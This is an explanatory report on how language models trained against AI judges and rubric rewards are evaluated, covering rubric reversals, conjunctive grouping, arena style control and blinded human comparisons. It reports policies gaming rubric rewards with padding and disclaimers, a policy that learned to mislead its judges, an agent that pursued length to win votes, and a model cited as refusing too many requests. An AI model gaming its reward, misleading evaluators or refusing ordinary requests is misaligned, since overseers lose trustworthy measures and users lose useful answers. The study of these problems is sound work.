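| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

An answer with one or two false claims scores 5 for factual correctness, and one with three or four scores 3. The average score fell from 4.85 to 4.00, or roughly one more false claim per answer.

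The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. The trained policy's score there had risen by about half, and judges with the rubric preferred it to the base model on 68% of prompts, excluding ties. Judges without the rubric still preferred the base model, on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the rubric-free result, because those judges never saw the rubrics and the policy was the same. The effect was probably smaller because the policy's answers lengthened less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

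In all four main runs, rubric-free judges preferred the base model to the trained one. With a stronger training judge, the overall rating fell by 0.95 instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But the science model trained with the stronger judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

The rubric-free instructions favoured short, accurate answers. Judges had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, also penalise padding. Instructions that emphasised thoroughness more might have produced a smaller reversal.

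### Criteria that reward including something

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics caused the reversal by rewarding what an answer contains and rarely penalising it for including what it should leave out. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of things like false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. The model could not classify the rest.

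During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add these disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, to almost any medical answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt from different checkpoints. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims was no higher, so the policy apparently made more errors because it made more claims.

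These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria. In a related test, Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about common mistakes from their rubrics and trained again. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without them. Such criteria may not help, or, as Gunjal and colleagues suggest, machine-written ones may be too vague to help. But HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to presence-based criteria, so its score could easily miss a benefit.

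### Physician criteria held out from training

The September 2026 study *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored its medical policies on two sets of criteria from HealthBench, and calls the two scores coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed checklist for each conversation, the same kind of rubric as those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. The experimenters kept these 34 criteria out of training.

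Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three training runs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the experimenters repeated the smaller model's runs, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

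The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on both sets of criteria, and no clinician rated them. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labeled, the model's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a balanced F1 measure, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Its agreement was lowest on the criteria for complex responses, at 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician.

The size of the loss also depends on the judge. Coverage rose 17.7 points and appropriateness fell only 8.2 when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training judge. Appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4 when scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Scores from all three judges show a loss, but it ranges from 8 to 28 points, so its direction is much better established than its size.

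### How easy criteria outweigh a vital one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the loss in medicine to the weighted sum. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$, and let $w_i$ be that criterion's weight. The expected reward is then

$$E[r]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by a given amount always earns the same number of points, no matter how easy the criterion is or what else the answer gets wrong. A reminder to drink water earns as many points as a correct decision about urgent care if the two have equal weight, even though the reminder is much easier to learn.

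The proposed remedy is conjunctive grouping, in which the criteria in a group earn points only if the answer meets all of them. If group $k$ has total weight $W_k$ and the answer meets each criterion independently of the others, the reward for raising $p_i$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial E[r]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_j w_j}\prod_{\substack{j\in k\\ j\neq i}}p_j$$

Suppose the reminder and the decision each have a tenth of the total weight, and the policy includes the reminder in 90% of its answers and the right decision in 20%. Under the weighted sum, raising either rate by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected reward. If the two form a group, the same increase adds 0.004 for the reminder and 0.018 for the decision, so the policy gains more from learning the harder skill.

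The study's full method, ProRubric, goes further than grouping. Before training, a model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites every group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names faults that cancel the group's points. For the car-accident prompt, the 32 criteria became four groups:

| Group | Weight | Some of the faults that cancel its points |
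|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | Presents the case as non-urgent, or doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations |
| Expected examination and tests | 36 | Leaves out CT imaging of both painful regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Ends without repeating the key safety message |

The long answer from the earlier example would now score 0 because it has a fault in every row. The short answer would also score 0, because it sends the patient to an emergency department without warning against eating and drinking, and it doesn't attempt the other three groups. Since the two rewards are equal, the policy would have nothing to learn from them. If the short answer added the missing warning, it would score 59/233, or about 0.25, and training would favor it.

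Strict grouping had a practical drawback in this example. When the experimenters merged all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of answers to a prompt.

### What the controls rule out

The experimenters trained the 4-billion-parameter model under many variants of the reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
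|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
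| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and hardly changed appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length is not the cause, but the results show only that it isn't the whole cause. Grouping the criteria produced answers that were longer than these shortened ones and scored nearly 8 points higher on appropriateness. Length could still be part of the cause, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

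A strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, restored most of the appropriateness but removed about two thirds of the coverage gain. Weaker penalties left appropriateness below 28. The training data don't seem to be the problem, since a model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers from the same data collection reached an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model.

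Grouping without rewording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. With the larger model, ProRubric recovered about half the loss. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, because having a judge read the whole checklist and give one overall rating worked just as well. The improvement appears to come from no longer awarding points for individual criteria.

The row with one added criterion also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. This criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the plain sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. It is nearly the same as the held-out criteria, so the improvement may not extend to other aspects of quality. With both ProRubric and the added criterion, appropriateness reached 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model.

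ProRubric still adds up the points from different groups, so extra material still raises the reward. In the study's editing test, deleting the critical recommendation lowered the reward by 2.2 points on the 100-point scale under ProRubric and by 0.9 under the weighted sum, so an answer can still omit the most important advice and lose few points.

### Results in science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies on science, dialogue and writing prompts. Two judges without the rubric compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's on 100 prompts for each of three training runs. A preference counted only if the judge chose the same answer regardless of which came first. The last column shows a separate test in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked answers against four general criteria: addressing the main request first, suiting the user, avoiding unnecessary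 material and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Trained policy preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Trained policy preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change on the general criteria, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 99% | 10% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 100% | 99% | +16.0 |

Training on a weighted sum therefore doesn't always make answers worse according to judges without a rubric. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy, which also scored higher on the general criteria. The study found no explanation for this improvement. One difference from medicine is that the writing rubrics gave almost no credit for merely naming a checklist item, so the policy could not raise its score much that way.

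The agreement on writing is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI judges did little better than chance on WritingPreferenceBench, where the texts had no obvious faults. But the untrained model here is small, and its drafts may have had obvious faults, which would make them easier to judge.

In dialogue, the gain is less certain. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy in 99 comparisons and the untrained model in 81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It had no consistent preference in most of the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro clearly preferred the trained policy, although the same judge gave it lower marks on the general criteria, mainly for unnecessary material.

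In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna, judging the same answers, favored the untrained model's. Yet when DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked for needless or repeated material, at most 1% of the trained policy's answers passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. Unlike GPT-5.6-luna, it evidently gave more weight to the added completeness than to the padding. Coverage on ResearchQA had risen from 51.8 to 62.9, so the longer answers contained more of what the benchmark's rubrics required.

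### Tests with known answers

GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key, so scoring it doesn't require deciding how much completeness is worth. Gunjal and colleagues' 7% gain on it was over the policy trained on plain ratings, but their rubric-trained policies also scored higher than the untrained model. They averaged ten runs and shuffled the answer options, which makes it less likely that the gain comes from a habit such as choosing the first option. They also chose the science training prompts to match GPQA-Diamond's topics, so the test shows transfer to a new format more than to new subject matter.

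*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers partial support. On GPQA-Diamond, its weighted-sum policies rose from 41.1% to 44.7% with the smaller model and from 42.9% to 49.8% with the larger one. But the test has only 198 questions, and one of the three smaller policies scored 39.4%, below the untrained model. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the smaller policies fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, while the larger ones stayed level. With ProRubric, the smaller model stayed nearly level at 65.1%.

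Exam scores can rise while written answers get worse, because a policy can learn more science and still obscure it with padding, as GPT-5.6-luna's verdicts suggest. The reverse happened with the larger model trained by imitation, which scored far above its untrained version on appropriateness but lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond. Its medical answers may well have improved, but it became less accurate elsewhere, which the medical criteria could not detect.

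Bansal, Amer and colleagues found gains on measures outside the rubric in a study of web-style search, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026). They trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. One part of the reward was an automatic check of whether the search found passages containing the answer. The other was a judge's score on a four-item rubric, which the team had derived from expert grades of about 100 rewritten queries.

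A separate model then answered each question from the passages found. Two judges that had no part in training rated these answers, given the correct answer but not the rubric. The policy trained on the search check alone received an average rating of 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the rubric to the reward raised this to about 0.755. Bansal and colleagues count this as three independent measures, but one of them is the average of the two judges' ratings.

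Their search results are more persuasive. Searching with the original questions returned the answer in the top three passages 71.9% of the time. Training on the search check alone left this rate unchanged, even though the check rewarded this outcome. Adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%, so the rubric seems to have produced a useful improvement that it did not measure. Each figure comes from one training run. Search queries are also short and leave little room for padding, so the result is weak evidence about rubric rewards for long answers.

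### Is a rubric-free judge the better standard?

The rubric-free judges in medicine preferred the shorter answers, although AI judges usually favor longer ones. This makes the reversal more convincing, because the usual bias would have worked against it. But both studies told their judges to penalize unnecessary length, and that instruction can overcorrect for the bias.

Taking the rubric away can also make a judge less accurate. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with altered versions of them. Judges of every size picked the approved version more often when they had the rubric, which helped small judges most. A rubric can help a judge detect that an answer has lost an important fact, but the judge may still give no weight to ten needless paragraphs or to a false claim that no criterion mentions.

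The two methods therefore make different errors, and agreement between them is more informative than either result alone. When they disagree, other evidence is needed to settle the question. For the medical runs, that evidence mostly points to a real loss in quality. Judges from four developers, working under two different sets of instructions, preferred the untrained models' answers, and scores on the held-out physician criteria also fell.

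For science, the remaining disagreement is about what readers need. Someone compiling every method for a literature review may want the longer answer, while someone with a single question may not. Another AI judge would only add a third verdict, so experimenters would have to ask the people who use the answers.

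## Rankings adjusted for length and formatting

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who asked the questions themselves, but people also tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), visitors compared chat models blind, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

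Longer answers may win because they contain more of what people need or because they look more thorough. Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates what the votes would have been if the answers had the same length and formatting.

### How votes become ratings

Models in an arena face different opponents, so their plain win rates aren't comparable. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by assigning each model a strength $\beta$. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

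$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arenas usually multiply these strengths by $400/\ln 10$, about 174, and add a constant, so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B and neither is compared with any other model, their strengths differ by $\ln(60/40)=0.405$, or 70 points.

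LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added four style features to this model. They are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, the program calculates $(f_A-f_B)/(f_A+f_B)$, where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the lengths of the two answers, then standardises the result so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

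The length coefficient was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If models A and B are equally good and format their answers alike, but A's answers are longer by a standardised difference of 1, A wins with probability $\sigma(0.249)=0.56$ and its unadjusted rating is about 43 points higher than B's.

How much longer A's answers are at a given standardised difference depends on how widely lengths vary in the arena. If the standard deviation of the relative difference in length were one third (an invented value), a standardised difference of 1 would mean answers twice as long. Answers four times as long, like those of the medical policies described earlier, would have a standardised difference of 1.8 and would win 61% of votes against equally good answers, a lead of 78 rating points.

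The adjusted rating is the strength $\beta$ estimated with the style terms in the formula. If A had won its 60 votes out of 100 with answers one standard deviation longer, the adjustment would attribute 43 points of its 70-point lead to length and leave 27. The regression can separate strength from length only because lengths vary from vote to vote, and a usually terse model sometimes gives the longer answer. Chatbot Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, so it assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

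### The 2024 change to Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing too many requests.

The style adjustment followed in August. These are some of the changes in rank, where models too close to separate can share a place:

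| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS described Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but it rose by at most one place in the published ranks. The two small models fell by much more.

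Formatting affected the rankings more than its small coefficients suggest. Adjusting for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 8th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it from 6th to 11th. The coefficients are small because longer answers also tend to have more lists and headers, so the regression splits their shared effect between length and formatting. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031.

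The style adjustment does not account for refusals, so if Claude lost votes by refusing reasonable requests, those losses still lower its adjusted rating. That is probably right for a measure of how useful the answers were.

According to Huang and colleagues, the adjusted ranking has been the default view of the leaderboard since May 2025. But the site, now called Arena, switched its leaderboard for web-search answers back to unadjusted ratings by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

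### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has the same problem, but with an AI judge in place of voters. On its leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline model against which the others competed. Dubois and colleagues modelled the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$P=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\Big)$$

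The first part is the general difference in strength. In the second, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the two answers' lengths and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The function $\tanh$ levels off for large values, so extra length counts for less and less. The last part accounts for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, written as $d_x$.

The method then works in three steps:

1. Fit the formula to the judge's preferences.
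2. Set the length term to zero, as if both answers to every instruction had been equally long.
3. Average the predicted preferences over the 805 instructions. This average is the length-controlled win rate.

Unlike Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient $\phi_m$ for each model.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and measured how far the win rates moved:

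| Model and win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt could raise GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 14 points without any training. The adjustment reduced that gain to under 2 points. The concise and detailed versions of Claude 2.1 still differed by 12 points after the adjustment. This could be leftover bias or a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

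Length control also raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covers only 38 models, and the bootstrap p-value for the improvement is 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

When Dubois and colleagues made this comparison, Chatbot Arena did not yet control for style, so they were comparing AlpacaEval with votes from people who tended to favor longer answers. The closer match after adjusting for length therefore suggests that the judge valued length more than people did, though people may still have valued it.

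Adjusting for length lowered the win rates of open models trained on preferences the most. One of them, tuned and filtered with the reward model PairRM, wrote 2,616 characters on average, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length, although the researchers had no versions of the models from before preference training to compare.

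A developer can also exploit the adjustment. In one test, the experimenters cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Most of the resulting answers were useless, and the raw win rate was accordingly low, at 3.7%. But in the regression, the short answers' losses counted as an effect of length, so the predicted win rate at equal length was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of $\phi_m$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

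### Arena-Hard and HealthBench

Arena-Hard can similarly adjust its judge's verdicts for length and Markdown. This removes the judge's measured preference for those features but doesn't correct its other weaknesses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy that learned to mislead its judges scored highly on Arena-Hard even with this adjustment. *Style Outweighs Substance* found more generally that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

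HealthBench needs a different kind of adjustment because its judge scores each answer separately instead of comparing it with another. To calculate the length-adjusted scores mentioned earlier, a developer needs a rule for how many points to deduct for extra text. In the earlier example, the judge adds 0.01 for every hundred words, and deducting that bonus removes exactly the false gain of 0.09. If half of the 0.09 had come from correct medical content, the deduction would also remove a real gain of 0.045.

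Adjusting a checklist score for length also doesn't make it measure anything the checklist leaves out. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the response limit did little to make the medical policy's answers more appropriate. A HealthBench score that stays high after adjustment is evidence that a policy didn't gain its points by length alone, but its answers may still have become less appropriate.

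### Length that carries content

LMSYS acknowledged that the same feature of a response may make it both longer and better. For example, a model that works through the steps of a reasoning question writes more and may also be right more often.

Let $\gamma$ be the pure effect of length on voters, and suppose that quality rises by $\delta$ for each standard deviation of extra length. The regression has no separate measure of quality, so it estimates a length coefficient of $\gamma+\delta$. The published value of 0.249 could be the sum of $\gamma=0.149$ and $\delta=0.100$. In that case, the adjustment takes 43 points from a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer, and 17 of those points reflect real quality. If $\gamma=0$, all 43 points would reflect real quality, and the votes would fit equally well.

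If extra text makes answers worse, $\delta$ is negative, and the adjustment hides part of a real loss. This could happen with policies trained against a judge, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that the longer answers tended to contain more false claims.

Some adjustments don't have this problem. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, so Arena added a term to correct for it. An answer's position doesn't affect its accuracy, so this correction doesn't hide differences in quality as long as the site assigns the sides at random. Correcting for loading time, as Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) does for its own arena, is less clear-cut. Speed doesn't make an answer more accurate, but people may reasonably prefer a model that responds faster.

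### Style and behavior that the terms miss

The four original style terms also miss many aspects of style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* noted that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and added two terms to the method: the number of emoji and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that a positive tone may accompany better answers, so adjusting for it, like adjusting for length, could remove real differences in quality.

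Adding more style terms can't solve the problem completely, because flattery, false confidence and invented details can leave an answer's length and formatting unchanged. Style terms also don't correct for how developers select the models they enter. This selection was at issue in the dispute over Meta's customised Llama 4 (Willison, 2025, quotes the site's statement) and in the dispute over private testing, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* discusses (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

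### Does the adjusted ranking measure quality better?

The most detailed recent test uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties. They measured each answer as it stood when the vote was cast, because about 11% of conversations continued afterwards.

The first adjustment covered five kinds of formatting. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning. Headers raised the odds by 22.3% when tested alone but by 9.1% when tested with the other formatting features, which shows how much these features overlap.

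A second version also included length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The effect of bold text fell to 11.0%. Length raised the odds by 8.3%, while varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%. Chatbot Arena's original adjustment has no term for vocabulary, and its length term doesn't capture the effect because vocabulary and length are almost unrelated in these data.

The adjustments changed the ranking considerably. The second version moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The live leaderboard has its own adjustment, style control, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many readers would find the adjusted order more plausible, but that is weak evidence for the method because they would be judging the ranking by what they already believed about the models.

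As a more independent test, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. They also compared them with LMArena, where people vote as well. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

| Comparison | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
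| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |
| LMArena, unadjusted | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| LMArena, style-controlled | 49 | 0.768 | 0.808 | 0.735 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks in the study and slightly raised it in all four comparisons with LMArena. The 95% interval for each difference includes zero. The seven benchmarks share many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The study found no decisive evidence that either the adjusted or the unadjusted ranking is better.

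Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because a model can be excellent at science questions and still write a poor letter in French. The most accurate ranking of chat answers may not be the one that best matches GPQA Diamond. The benchmark comparisons also leave out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, whose ranks changed a lot on the live site.

When formatting was considered alone, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% after a single exchange, but by only 7.4% after several. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles follow-up questions. However, users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

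Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side and running experiments in which arenas randomly vary the formatting of answers but not their content. LMSYS also planned randomised trials in 2024. Such experiments would be a much better way to measure how much formatting itself sways voters, although length is harder to change without changing an answer's content.

### New estimates from RSI Arena

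The size of the adjustment also depends on the voters and the models. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model for six days, and people voted on the results. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. The researchers estimated the style coefficients separately for each round:

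| Votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round (95% interval) | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| Second round (95% interval) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

One standard deviation of extra length adds 29 rating points in the first round and 68 in the second. With only 795 and 1,096 votes, this change could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 by a rough calculation from the intervals). The coefficient for lists differs more clearly from Chatbot Arena's, which lies below both rounds' intervals. A developer therefore can't safely apply one arena's coefficients to another.

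The experiment also shows how far an adjusted rating can differ from people's choices. NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's assistant version of the base model, took part in both rounds as a reference. In the second round, its unadjusted rating was 1,134, against 1,041 for the model trained by GPT-6 Astra. With style control, the two were nearly level, with NVIDIA Instruct at 1,054 and the other model at 1,061. Yet in extra contests between them, some of which used web search and didn't count towards the ratings, people chose NVIDIA Instruct 39 times and the other model 18 times. The adjusted ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, but people voted on the answers as written.

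### One model before and after training

An experimenter can apply style control to a training run by having the base model and the trained policy answer the same prompts, collecting preferences between the answers, and reporting the win rate with and without adjusting for length and formatting. If the policy's lead disappears after adjustment, the gain is tied to length or formatting. The gain may still reflect better answers, because a policy that has learned to give complete answers will usually write more. If the lead remains, the measured style features don't explain it, but tone, false confidence or any other unmeasured change still could.

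The result can also depend heavily on the length coefficient. Suppose voters prefer the trained policy in 65% of comparisons, its answers are always four times as long as the base model's, and formatting is equal. With the invented spread of lengths from before, the three published coefficients give these adjusted win rates:

| Length coefficient | Adjusted win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|
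| 0.169 (RSI Arena, first round) | 58% |
| 0.249 (Chatbot Arena, 2024) | 54% |
| 0.394 (RSI Arena, second round) | 48% |

The same votes could therefore indicate a moderate gain, a small gain or a slight loss. Estimating the coefficient from these comparisons alone wouldn't show which is right. If the policy's answers are always four times as long, the data contain no pairs of similar length, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of training. If they vary from, say, three to five times as long, the regression would produce an estimate, but predicting the result at equal length would require extrapolating far outside the data.

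Changes in the RSI Arena models illustrate these problems. The agents could read human votes and choose their own training methods, so the models' gains didn't come from an AI judge's rewards alone. But one agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. Another selected prompts and checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with the votes only about as well as answer length did.

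The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's adjusted rating relative to NVIDIA Instruct rose by 172 points. Much of this gain may be real, because the model often gave very short answers in the first round. But length changed so much that the adjustment may not have removed its full effect. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points with almost no change in length (326 tokens before, 322 after), so length is very unlikely to explain its gain.

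The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points after adjustment for length and formatting, but it had two problems that no such adjustment could have revealed. Its score for giving harmful help on StrongREJECT, a safety test, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Its results on capability benchmarks also fell, mostly because many of its answers no longer followed the format that the scoring programs needed.

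Experimenters can reduce the need for extrapolation by changing the lengths of the answers. They can ask the base model for more detail and the trained policy for less until their answers are similar in length, then compare them again. If asking for detail lets the base model match the policy, training has achieved little more than a sentence in the prompt would. If the policy still wins at equal length, its advantage can't be due to length, and experimenters can then have people judge those answers without knowing which model wrote them.

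## Blinded human evaluation of models trained on judge scores

Arena voters don't know which model wrote an answer, but they ask their own questions, and anyone can vote. To test a training run, an experimenter can keep the blinding and choose the prompts, the raters and the number of ratings. The raters compare answers from only the base model and the trained policy. If qualified raters prefer the trained policy's answers, errors peculiar to the training judge can't explain the preference, and neither can a gap in the judge's rubric, unless the raters use the same rubric.

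### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose prompts that nobody used for training, for tuning the judge or for picking the checkpoint.
2. Have the base model and the trained policy answer each prompt under the same settings, and pair the two answers. Pairing prevents a few unusually easy prompts from favoring one model.
3. Hide everything that could reveal which model wrote an answer or how a judge scored it. *PAST-Bench* (2026) went further when two of its authors scored 48 samples to check a judge. They couldn't see the judge's score, the model, the software around it, the run or each other's scores.
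4. Randomise which answer comes first, separately for each pair.
5. Recruit raters who can recognise the errors that matter and have no stake in the result.
6. Ask which answer is better overall before showing any rubric, and let raters call a tie.
7. Have several raters read the same pair independently, to measure how far they agree.
8. Before collecting any ratings, write down the number of pairs, the main question, the treatment of ties and the statistical test.

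The last step stops experimenters from choosing an analysis that happens to favor their model, or from checking the results repeatedly and ending the study once they look good. If they test for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points in the study, they have about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" one even when the trained model is no better or worse than its base model.

### How many pairs to collect

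Suppose that raters would choose the trained policy's answer in a share $p$ of all comparisons that don't end in a tie. The power of a test is the probability that it detects such a preference. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of decisive pairs needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

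| True preference for the trained policy | Decisive pairs needed | Total pairs if a fifth end in ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 59 |
| 60% | 194 | 243 |
| 55% | about 780 | about 980 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons, so small studies can confirm large gains but provide little evidence about small ones. If each model wins 50 of 100 comparisons, not counting ties, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 40% to 60%, which is consistent with a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

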